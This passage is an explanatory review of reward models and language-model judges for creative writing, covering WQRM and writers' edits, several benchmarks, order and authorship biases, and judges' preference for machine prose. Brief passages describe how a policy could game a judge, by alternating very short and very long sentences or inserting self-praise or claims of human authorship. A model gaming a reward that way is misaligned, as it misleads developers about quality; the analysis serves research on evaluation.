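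The team did not train a policy against StoryReward, but one of their checks suggests how that might go wrong. They used a statistic called kurtosis to measure how often a story contains unusually short or long sentences. The stories that StoryReward picked scored 12% higher on this measure than the benchmark's best stories, and 13% higher when its pick was wrong. Xia and colleagues suggest that StoryReward favors uneven sentence lengths because the human stories in its training data had them. This preference does limited harm in best-of-N, but a policy in training could raise its score by alternating three-word sentences with sixty-word ones.

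## What does a reward model learn from professional writers' edits?

Unlike votes, a writer's edits to a story show which words the writer objected to and what they wanted instead. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) on such edits. They used only 1,000 edited paragraphs, whereas *LitBench* has almost 44,000 training pairs.

### How the writers worked

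The edits come from LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), a collection that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) describe in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* They took published paragraphs, about three-quarters of them fiction from *The New Yorker*, and used GPT-4o to turn each one into a writing prompt. They then split the prompts among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which wrote new paragraphs averaging 205 words. The models were told to avoid clichés and ornamental language, so any clichés the writers found were there despite that instruction.

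Eighteen writers, all from master's programmes in creative writing, edited the results as much or as little as they liked. They scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it. In 2024 the collection held 1,057 paragraphs with 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph, and the version used for WQRM held 1,282 paragraphs. The writers earned $100 per batch of 25 paragraphs, so each before-and-after pair cost $4, compared with about $13 for a ranked pair in the team's earlier study of *New Yorker* stories.

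Edited pairs are also more informative than pairs of separate drafts. A draft and its edited version share a subject and differ only where the writer changed something. Two separate drafts may differ in dozens of ways and both be bad, so labeling the better one teaches a model little about why it is better.

The weakness of this design is that nobody chose blind between the two versions. The team assumed that the edited one was better, and writers scored their own work. The assumption seems safe on average, since writers whom the team later asked to rank versions of the same paragraph largely preferred those edited by another writer.

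### What the writers changed

The team first had eight writers edit 200 paragraphs and describe each problem in their own words, then merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories. In the full collection, awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, needless exposition for 18% and cliché for 17%. The rest dealt with purple prose (ornate writing that draws attention to itself), missing detail and inconsistent tenses.

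Needless exposition includes padding and spelling out subtext that readers could have inferred. In one machine-written paragraph, an expressway loomed like a "concrete behemoth" over a desolate landscape, and after editing it "cast a long shadow". Another passage, about sobs from a "deep well of unspoken expectations", now begins "She cried." But some edits added information. A machine had written of "unsaid words that floated between them", and the editor explained that the character hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black.

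Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others about six. The three agreed moderately well on which passages needed work. All of them objected to a simile that described numbers as "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One deleted it, one replaced it with a plain statement and one replaced it with a new image. A reward model trained on such edits will probably learn what writers dislike more reliably than what they would prefer.

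Of the seven categories, only cliché depends on knowing other texts. Each writer edited between 23 and 125 machine-written paragraphs, so they were well placed to notice it. One emailed the team to point out how often "seem to" appeared before a verb. The word "unspoken" occurs in about 15% of the machine-written paragraphs.

However, the edits contain much less information about original ideas. By an automatic measure of similarity, 70% of the replacements and insertions kept the meaning of the original, although Chakrabarty and colleagues admit that their cutoff was fairly arbitrary. The writers were mostly rewording the machine's ideas. In one paragraph, a woman returns to her late mother's kitchen and grief settles on her "like a heavy blanket". An editor can cut the simile, but has little room within a single paragraph to question whether the premise is original.

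### Turning an edit into training examples

In one LAMP paragraph, the narrator sits in a car during a storm, waiting for a phone call. The writer's edits included cutting a line in which the rain beat in time with the narrator's heart, and they raised the paragraph's score from 3.3 to 7.0. Chakrabarty and colleagues made four training examples from each paragraph. Two are preference pairs, one with the draft first and one with the edited version first, so that the model can't learn to favour a text because of its position. The other two are the draft and the edited version on their own, each with its score. The 1,000 training paragraphs yielded 4,000 examples.

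Those scores are adjusted versions of the writers' original ones, because some writers were much harsher than others. One gave the drafts a median score of 7, while another gave a median of 2. The team expressed each score as a distance from that writer's own average, measured in standard deviations, and then converted the results back to a scale from 1 to 10. This removes differences in harshness if each writer received drafts of about the same quality.

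The most accurate version of WQRM is built on ModernBERT-Large, a small encoder, which is a language model that reads text but doesn't write it. For a scored example, an extra layer turns the list of numbers the encoder produces into a score, as in other scalar reward models. Here, though, the score must lie between 1 and 10, and the loss is the square of the error. If the storm draft's correct score is 3.3 and the model gives it 5.3, the loss is 4. For a preference pair, the encoder reads both paragraphs together, and the model compares their two lists by the angle between them.

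The scored examples give WQRM's scores a meaning on their own, unlike those of the Bradley–Terry models described earlier. A 7 from WQRM is an estimate of the mark that a typical LAMP writer would give. Scores for stories written to different prompts should therefore be comparable in principle.

The team also trained a much larger generative model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on the same edits. Trained on preference pairs alone, it reached 57.6% accuracy on the team's benchmark. Adding explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its training examples raised this to 70.2%, still below the encoder's 74.3%. Having the model write its own explanation before its verdict raised accuracy to 67.3%, whereas a similar step made *LitBench*'s judge less accurate.

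### The Writing Quality benchmark

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested WQRM on their Writing Quality benchmark, which has five collections of paired texts and 4,729 judgements in all. The table gives the accuracy of WQRM, two prompted judges from OpenAI (o3 and GPT-4o) and Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text.

| Collection | Texts compared | Source of the label | WQRM | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
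|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published author and machine imitation | Assumed | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and machine stories | Experts | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| LAMP test set | Machine draft, writer's edit, machine's edit | Experts | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Published author and student imitation | Assumed | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
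| LM Arena | Two chatbot answers | Crowd votes | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
| Mean | | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 65.0% |

Synthetic Mirror pairs 280 paragraphs by authors such as Alice Munro and Jhumpa Lahiri with imitations that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from summaries. When GPT-4o judged the pairs, it chose the human paragraph only 7.5% of the time.

The team prints one such choice, between a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux and a language model's version of the same scene. Ernaux describes a dinner in a mirrored restaurant in Tours, where the staff treated the narrator's party with contempt because they weren't ordering à la carte. In the model's version, the narrator looks back on "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model preferred its own version and praised its focus and emotional depth. LAMP's writers would probably have cut the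 line about social class as needless exposition.

No reader compared the Synthetic Mirror pairs, since the team assumed that the published author's paragraph was better. The LAMP test set is better evidence about the judges because three writers ranked each set of versions, all of which began as the same machine draft. Every prompted judge scored between 37% and 42%, well below chance, so these judges had a consistent preference for versions the writers ranked lower. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's mean accuracy across the benchmark from 40.9% to 54.3%, but its accuracy on LAMP reached only 40.3%.

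### How much of the task is spotting machine prose?

WQRM leads o3 by ten points overall, but the overall score is an unweighted mean across datasets, so the 144 judgements from Art or Artifice count as much as the 1,959 from LM Arena. If every judgement counts equally, WQRM scores 70% and o3 58%.

A bigger problem is that Pangram, which only estimates whether a machine wrote the text, reaches 65.0%, slightly above o3. On Synthetic Mirror, the human text is always the right answer, so a good detector can answer every item correctly without judging quality. Leaving that collection out reduces WQRM's lead over o3 to about four points, all of which come from the LAMP test set, which resembles WQRM's training data. On the other three collections, o3 averages 71% and WQRM 66%.

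WQRM is therefore much better than o3 at choosing between versions of one machine-written paragraph, but it isn't a better judge of writing in general. Choosing between versions is closer to what a judge does in training than choosing between Munro and an imitation. Detecting AI text can't explain most of WQRM's advantage, because the detector Pangram reached only 56.5% on the LAMP test set.

Style Mimic contains only human writing. 28 students on master's programmes imitated passages by authors including Haruki Murakami and Zadie Smith, and the team again counted the original as better. WQRM picked the original in 67.3% of cases. Over 150 different pairs, that is too far above 50% to be luck, so WQRM has learned something about prose that applies to human writers too. But o3 did just as well, and OpenAI's earlier o1 reached 68.7%. The prompted judges' scores may be inflated, since some of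 the originals were probably in their training data.

WQRM scored 51.0% on LM Arena, where users of a chatbot website vote for the better of two answers. This is no better than guessing. Lay readers' tastes differ from experts', so a model trained on writers' edits might do badly here. The votes also seem noisy, because no judge scored above 60%. Length could be another reason, since LM Arena's answers run to as many as 2,500 words and WQRM trained only on single paragraphs. But the evidence on longer texts is mixed. WQRM scored 80.6% on the complete stories in Art or Artifice, whereas a reward model fitted to professional writers' edits did no better than guessing on StoryRMB.

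### Would newer judges do better?

The prompted judges in the benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025. Their scores on Synthetic Mirror rose quickly over that period, from 7.5% for GPT-4o to 25.8% for o1 and 67.7% for o3. No one appears to have published a rerun with models from late 2026.

Newer models would very likely do better on the pairs of human and machine texts, but the improvement would be hard to interpret. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 72 language models could tell if a person or a machine had written a text. On prose, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. Fable 5.2 also named the writer of all 15 stories by very popular authors, which were published after its training data ended. A current model could therefore score close to 100% on Synthetic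 Mirror by recognising a machine's style or Munro's, without having better taste. A fair rerun would need unpublished work by little-known writers.

A model that can recognise machine prose may still prefer it. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 judged sections of academic papers, some written by the papers' expert authors and some by the two models. The judges ranked the models' sections higher, both in direct comparisons and when scoring each section against a rubric written by a language model. The preference therefore probably didn't end with GPT-4o, although academic prose isn't fiction and neither judge is among the very latest models.

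### Choosing the best of twenty edits

To see whether WQRM's scores were useful in practice, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to edit in three steps: list the weak phrases in a draft, propose a replacement for each, and make the replacements. The models produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. The team scored every version with WQRM and discarded any that scored below the original draft.

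Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each draft, with three writers judging each one. The versions were the original, the edit WQRM scored highest and another edit chosen at random. Their mean ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.58 for the top-scoring edit, 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. The random edit ranked only slightly better than the original, so most of the gain came from WQRM's selection. The random edits had also passed WQRM's first filter, so edits chosen without it might have ranked even worse.

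WQRM agreed with the writers more often when its scores were further apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. This makes WQRM useful for finding one good version among 20. It would be less useful late in reinforcement learning if the policy's drafts had become similar, because training would then reward drafts based on small differences in score.

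Some of the preference may have been for shorter text. LAMP's editors made more than twice as many deletions as insertions, and in the published example, the winning version is about a third shorter than the draft. The nine writers also came from the same kind of master's programme as LAMP's editors. The study therefore shows that WQRM can predict that group's taste in new paragraphs, but not whether other readers would agree.

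The scores respond to individual edits. The team undid the writers' changes to the LAMP test paragraphs and restored them one at a time. Each restored edit raised the median score by 0.2, although WQRM's training data included no half-edited paragraphs. In an outside test, *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared WQRM's scores with the number of faults that annotators had marked. The correlation was 0.48 for news articles and 0.19 for passages from a web-search collection, which the researchers took as a sign that quality falls as faults increase. The second correlation is weak, so WQRM's scores are of little use for judging writing of that kind.

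### Adding prize-winning prose

Chakrabarty and colleagues also wanted to compare language models with accomplished human writers, but WQRM wasn't suited to this. The best prose in its training data was machine-written text that someone had edited to improve it, so it couldn't learn from that data how much higher to score a paragraph by a major author.

The team added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and gave each a score of 10. They also added 80 paragraphs that master's students had published in literary magazines and gave each 7.5, the midpoint between an average score of 5 and a perfect 10. No reader scored any of these paragraphs. The team then retrained WQRM and used it to score passages from Style Mimic alongside language models' attempts at the same scenes.

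When the models worked from a prompt of about 30 words, their median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, against 8.9 for the award-winning authors. The team takes the authors' high scores as evidence that WQRM generalises, since it had trained on only five authors. But those five were among the authors in Style Mimic. More importantly, every training paragraph written by a human from the start scored at least 7.5, while the machine drafts averaged around 5. A model could have learned from this to give high scores to anything that didn't look machine-written.

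The students' results fit that suspicion. Their imitations had a median score of 8.6, close to the award-winning authors' scores and well above the 7.5 that the team had assigned to student work. But the students were copying those authors' styles, so their paragraphs may have deserved some of the extra marks.

Other results suggest that the scores reflect more than whether a human or a machine wrote the text. When the team gave the language models a prompt of 150 to 200 words with the events and details of the published passage, the newest models' median scores rose to about 7, although the text was still machine-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the rise to the prompt, which left the models less to invent. If they are right, WQRM penalises a lack of invention to some extent, even though its training data came mostly from edits to wording. But a paragraph full of a human author's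 details may also look less machine-written, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

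## How accurate are judges when errors and length are held equal, and does prompting help?

A judge can pass many of the tests described so far without literary taste, by recognising machine prose, as the detector Pangram does, preferring the longer text, or looking for mistakes. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these shortcuts in *Beyond Correctness*. Every text in their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, comes from a language model, and they aimed to match the two texts in each pair for correctness and length.

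### An all-machine benchmark

WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese. Two creative-writing instructors outlined the writing tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded each outline into a full prompt. One prompt is for a poem that portrays a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now a storage cabinet, as a guardian of family memories. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had bad grammar or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the prompt.

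Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored responses from 0 to 3. A 3 is original and good enough to publish, a 2 is competent but predictable, a 1 follows a formula, and a 0 is unusable. The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. In English, the median score was 3 for preferred texts and 2 for rejected ones, so a typical pair has one original text and one that is competent but predictable. A judge that rewards only polish should struggle to pick the better one.

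The texts are matched less closely than the team's summary suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, but a judge that always chose the longer text might still beat guessing. The pairs may also differ in correctness. The guidelines covered grammar and how well a text followed the prompt, so annotators may have rejected some texts for ordinary mistakes that the filter missed. The benchmark also counts functional documents such as résumés and meeting minutes as creative writing, and fiction is only one of its eight genres.

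### What the judges scored

Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models and 14 prompted judges. Across both languages, the four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and the prompted judges averaged 53.9%. The best generative reward model, from the RM-R1 family, reached 81.8% in English. RM-R1 models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The table gives the results for all seven reward models and three of the prompted judges.

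| Judge | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
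| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| o3 | Prompted | 48.1% | 42.0% |

Scores varied widely around the averages. On 1,200 pairs, random guessing would score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of tests, so Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than chance. Both models wrote some of the benchmark's texts, so a bias towards their own work could have affected their scores. In Chinese, o3 did significantly worse than chance, choosing the text the annotators rejected more often than the one they preferred.

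The scalar average is a poor guide to what scalar models can do, because all four were off-the-shelf models and one, AceMath-7B, was built to judge mathematics. A scalar model trained on literary preferences might do much better, as *LitBench*'s did on Reddit stories.

Accuracy also varied widely by genre and, within a genre, by judge. On English fiction, the prompted judges ranged from 41% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of the English poetry pairs but only 35% of the English scriptwriting pairs, and AceMath-7B agreed with them on only 18% of the Chinese poetry pairs. Ying and colleagues take the differences between genres as evidence that judges rely on superficial habits specific to each genre.

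Some of the swings may be due to chance, because several genres have very few pairs. Judging from the scores, poetry has about 25 pairs in English and 11 in Chinese, although the team describes a minimum of 20 per category in each language. On the Chinese poems, AceMath-7B's 18% is therefore two right out of 11, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B's 82% is nine. With 21 judges and 16 combinations of genre and language, a few extreme scores would appear by chance. Chance is a weaker explanation for the English scripts, where 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% and three judges were right on only four of about 23 pairs. These judges probably share a preference that the annotators didn't have.

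### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging creative writing well may require a model to reason before giving a verdict. But their main comparison is between the average of four scalar models in two languages (52.7%) and the best of three generative models in one language (81.8%). The three generative models average about 65% across both languages, and one model accounts for most of their lead over the scalar models. In English, the other two scored 56.8% and 62.5%, no better than the best scalar model, which scored 62.6%.

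The 81.8% also did not replicate. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.8% for the same model on the English pairs. For the smaller of the two DeepSeek-based models, it reports 57.4%, which is within a point of the original figure. A general difference in method would probably have changed both scores, so a problem with the 81.8% is the more likely explanation. With 59.8% in its place, the three generative models average about 60% in English, and none beats the best scalar model.

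The results show other signs of errors. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, even in the January 2026 revision. Unrelated models would almost never match so exactly, so one row is probably a copy of the other. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score of 85.9% on English scripts is also odd, because the other judges' scores imply 23 pairs, and no whole number of correct answers out of 23 gives 85.9%.

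The order of the texts may explain part of the gap. If the preferred text usually came in the same position, a judge that favoured that position would score higher regardless of how well it assessed the writing. Ying and colleagues don't mention swapping the order. On other benchmarks, Xu and colleagues found that reversing the order changed RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about five points on average and by up to 12. Changes of that size are too small to explain the whole 22-point gap, unless the model is more sensitive to order on long creative texts.

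Ying and colleagues' own results for prompted judges also suggest that reasoning helps little. Models with explicit reasoning were no more accurate than the others, and the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was only 0.08. They acknowledge this in their discussion, calling explicit reasoning "no panacea".

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran a cleaner test by switching reasoning on and off in one model, Qwen3-32B, on 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs. Averaged over two prompts, the model's accuracy was 61.1% without reasoning and 63.8% with it. With so few pairs, that difference is too small to be good evidence that reasoning helps.

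In *LitBench*, written reasoning lowered a trained judge's accuracy. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, reports a similar result. A leading scalar model and a generative one scored almost the same on reasoning tasks (65.9% and 65.7%), but on writing tasks the scalar model scored 67.7% and the generative one 62.4%. One suggested explanation is that the writing responses were the longest in the benchmark, so differences in formatting and phrasing may have interfered with the generative model's judgments.

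The best evidence that reasoning helps judges is still the Alibaba judge built by Li and colleagues, which was rewarded for correct verdicts on stories. Reasoning may help judges trained this way, but the WritingPreferenceBench results don't show that reasoning is what makes a judge good.

Telling machine texts apart may be hard even for judges with relevant training. Xia and colleagues trained StoryReward specifically for stories, but it still lagged on the part of their benchmark that contained only machine-written stories. They suggest that picking the best of several good and similar machine stories remains a challenge.

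### Showing each pair in both orders

The easiest safeguard for a developer who can't train a judge is to show it each pair of texts in both orders, as Chen and colleagues did. They tested newer models than Ying and colleagues did, though none of the strongest models available in late 2026. No judge scored above 64%, and many verdicts changed when the order of the texts was reversed.

When a judge picks the first text in both orders, or the second in both, it contradicts itself and is right exactly once, so the pair scores 50% regardless of the texts. The last column excludes these pairs and shows the judge's accuracy on those where its verdict was stable.

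| Judge | Accuracy | Verdict changed with order | Implied accuracy when stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

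A consistent judge is not necessarily an accurate one. Kimi-K2.6 almost always gave the same verdict on a pair but was barely more accurate than guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on most pairs but was right on about 72% of the rest. That figure comes from only about 100 pairs, so it could easily be off by nine points either way.

Discarding the unstable pairs would therefore help some judges much more than others. When Xu and colleagues prepare preference pairs for DPO, they keep only those on which the two verdicts agree. In online training they average the two verdicts instead, so a text that wins in one order and loses in the other gets a reward of one half. But a developer who kept only the consistent pairs would lose about three in five with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

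### Scores, examples and rubrics

A prompt can ask a judge to score each text separately or to choose the better of two. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains models on both long and short creative writing, uses a pairwise judge. The paper argues that people find it easier to say which text is better than to give a mark, and that a comparison depends less on how difficult the prompt was. It also predicts that a pairwise judge will be harder to fool with length. These arguments are reasonable, but a pairwise judge can still prefer the longer text. Scoring texts separately avoids bias from the order in which they appear, though a coarse scale produces many ties.

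Worked examples have helped unevenly, as GPT-4o's results on the Writing Quality benchmark showed.

Rubrics barely changed accuracy on creative writing in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the eight judges averaged 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. GPT-5.2 gained almost five points, while the other seven stayed level or fell slightly. Rubrics did help the same judges on one set of research reports, raising their average from 55% to 71%. It is probably easier to specify what a research report should cover than what makes a story original.

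A judge can also write its own rubric, but a bad one may mislead it. In *C2* (2026), a study of general tasks, self-written rubrics lowered a small reasoning judge's average accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8%.

Xu and colleagues tried to fix this by training two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model, one to write a rubric for each prompt and the other to compare two texts against it. They alternated between training the two copies, rewarding each when the final verdict matched the preference label. The resulting system, Rubric-ARM, reached 63.2% accuracy on the English WritingPreferenceBench pairs, compared with 60.3% for an earlier system trained only to imitate example rubrics and verdicts.

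Xu and colleagues call this the best result among the methods they compared, but they left out Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-1.5-Pro, which had both scored higher with an ordinary prompt, though they are presumably much larger models. Rubric-ARM was trained on general preference data, so a rubric drawn from expert writers' reasons might do better.

### Ranking poems in batches

The most favourable result for prompted judges comes from poetry. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) used 90 poems that earlier researchers had sorted into three classes by where they appeared. Thirty "good" poems came from *Poetry* magazine, thirty "medium" ones from magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and thirty "bad" ones from a beginners' forum, where they had received no positive feedback.

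When GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus read one poem at a time, they placed 52% and 60% of the poems in the right class, compared with 33% for guessing. Their classifications correlated with the true classes at 0.62 and 0.57. They put too many poems in the middle class, and an older version of GPT-4 didn't call any poem bad.

To force sharper distinctions, the researchers asked the models to rank poems against one another. Ranking all 90 by quality in one prompt left Claude's correlation at 0.57, and GPT-4o usually failed to return a complete list. The researchers then drew 100 sets of 15 poems, each with five from every class, and averaged each poem's position across the sets it appeared in. This raised the correlation to 0.87 for Claude and 0.82 for GPT-4o.

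Lay readers in the earlier study had done far worse on the same poems. Their quality ratings correlated at −0.33 with the classes, so they tended to prefer the beginners' poems to those in *Poetry*. Their highest correlation was 0.38, for novelty, which suggests they could tell to some extent that the magazine's poems were unlike others but didn't think this made them better.

Judging poems in small batches explains only part of the improvement. Each poem's final position averaged about 17 rankings, whereas the single-poem test gave each poem one of only three labels. Averaging reduces random error, and a full ranking records finer differences than three labels can. A developer could get some of the same benefit by asking for a more detailed score several times and averaging the results.

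The test was also easier than choosing between drafts from the same policy, because there is a wide gap between the leading poetry magazine and ignored posts on a beginners' forum. The classes were based on editors' decisions, and no expert rated the poems for the study.

Another problem is that the prompts apparently included the poets' names, since they asked the models to list the poems by author and title. The researchers modelled their method on the consensual assessment technique, which requires anonymity. A poet published in *Poetry* is far more likely to appear in a model's training data than someone posting on a beginners' forum, so the models may have recognised some of the names.

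The most worrying result for rewarding originality is that Claude gave each group of poems similar average scores on two opposite questions. When asked how unlike other poems each poem was, it gave the "good" poems an average of 10.8 points out of 15. When asked how similar each was to other poems, it gave them 11.2, though a high score on one question should mean a low score on the other. The "bad" poems averaged 4.3 and 4.1. Claude apparently formed one general impression of each poem and used it to answer both questions, so a judge asked to score originality may not be measuring it.

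### Telling the judge who wrote it

A judge's verdict can also depend on what the judge is told about the author. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story in 99 ways. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of the retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same styles. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which of two passages better matched the named style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw reversed labels.

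| Judges | GPT-4's version chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models showed a larger effect than people did. The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, but the effect was about as large when the labels said only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and when one credited "an award-winning AI". Deference to a famous writer therefore probably doesn't explain it. The effect also appeared with writing by models other than GPT-4. In a second study, 14 models judged one another's versions against Queneau's, and reversing the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points.

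The labels mattered even when the judges could have checked a simple rule. One exercise is a lipogram, here a text that avoids the letter *e*. Wright's translation never uses the letter, but GPT-4's version uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 64% of the time when it was credited to a human. Among people, that share fell from 39% to 18%, although only about 30 people judged the exercise in each condition.

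The models' explanations changed along with their verdicts. They praised Wright's phonetic spelling of Cockney speech as authentic when the labels were correct, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the same spelling "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were reversed. Models made 5,846 comparisons under both sets of labels and changed their choice in 32.5% of them. In nearly all of those cases, the model also switched to favouring the other text on at least one of its stated criteria.

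The models' arguments about novelty were more stable than most, reversing in 13% of cases, compared with 30% for arguments about whether a text followed the rules of its style. Haverals and Martin suggest that Queneau's versions were distinctive enough for the models to recognise them as unconventional, whatever the label. This is modestly encouraging, but those versions are conspicuously experimental, and novelty in a typical short story is much less obvious.

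Haverals and Martin asked only which passage fitted a style better, so the effect might be smaller or larger for judgments of overall quality. The models gave their reasons after choosing, so we can't tell whether reasoning first would have reduced the bias. The study does show that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a model chose well, since the same model could write one for either passage.

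Other facts about an author may have similar effects. In a blog post, *When Evaluating Literary Fiction, Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*, a novelist reports that Gemini 3 gave a 450,000-word novel 87 out of 100, but gave it 35 after the novelist added a sentence saying that the publisher had rejected the author's other work 14 times. This is an anecdote about one book, but it suggests that a short remark in the prompt may affect the score as much as the text does, even when the text is very long.

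A developer can leave such remarks out of the prompt, but the policy can still put them in the text that the judge reads. If a note about an award-winning human author raised the score, training would make such notes more common, as it did with the self-praise that Jia and colleagues observed.

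## What do language-model judges prefer that human readers do not?

Even when the author's name is hidden, a language-model judge may favour some kinds of prose for reasons that readers don't share. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a language model rate the same 200 stories without being told who wrote them. The people found the human and machine stories about equally creative, while the language model gave every machine story full marks for creativity.

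### Two hundred stories, rated blind

The 100 human stories were a random sample from r/WritingPrompts. Five language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 20 stories for other prompts from the forum. A group of 115 volunteers scored the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, using a short definition of each. A story was novel if its core idea was fresh, original if it avoided the clichés of other texts on its topic, and surprising if it took an unexpected turn.

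The judge was Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and it used the same definitions. The team first asked it for all 11 scores at once, but the scores rose and fell together, which made it harder to distinguish a fluent, derivative story from a rough, inventive one. They then asked for each score in a separate conversation. The table gives the average scores for seven of the qualities.

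| Quality | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

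On average, people rated the machine stories slightly higher on 10 of the 11 qualities. Only the differences in elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity (a genuine and personal voice) were significant by the usual test, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for making 11 comparisons. People rated the human stories higher only on surprise, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

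The judge preferred the machine stories on all 11 qualities, and every difference was significant. Tutone and colleagues take this as evidence of a strong bias, but the size of the gap varies a lot. On creativity, the judge put the machine stories ahead by 0.10 points, and people put them ahead by 0.11. The judge's gap is significant only because its scores hardly vary. Its average of 4.90 for the human stories is what you would get if ten stories in a hundred scored 4 and the rest scored 5.

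The evidence for bias is much stronger on novelty, where the judge's gap was 0.70 points and people's was 0.15, and on originality, where the gaps were 0.32 and 0.05. The judge's true gaps may be larger, since it can't score a story above 5. The judge therefore differed from people most clearly on whether a story's idea was fresh, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a judge to reward originality.

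A judge that gives every machine story a 5 for originality can't help a developer choose between two of them. With GRPO, a group of drafts that all score 5 would give the policy nothing to learn from, because each draft's score would equal the group's average. The prompt may be part of the cause, since it told the judge to give a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality, and most competent stories contain clear evidence of some creativity. A finer scale or a direct comparison between stories would probably have separated them better.

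### Is this self-preference?

Tutone and colleagues call the judge's leaning a self-preference bias, citing earlier research in which language models favoured their own writing. But the judge, Llama, didn't write any of these stories, so if it was responding to authorship at all, it was responding to something machine stories have in common. GPT-4o's preference for machine imitations over published authors is easier to explain as self-preference, because GPT-4o wrote some of the imitations.

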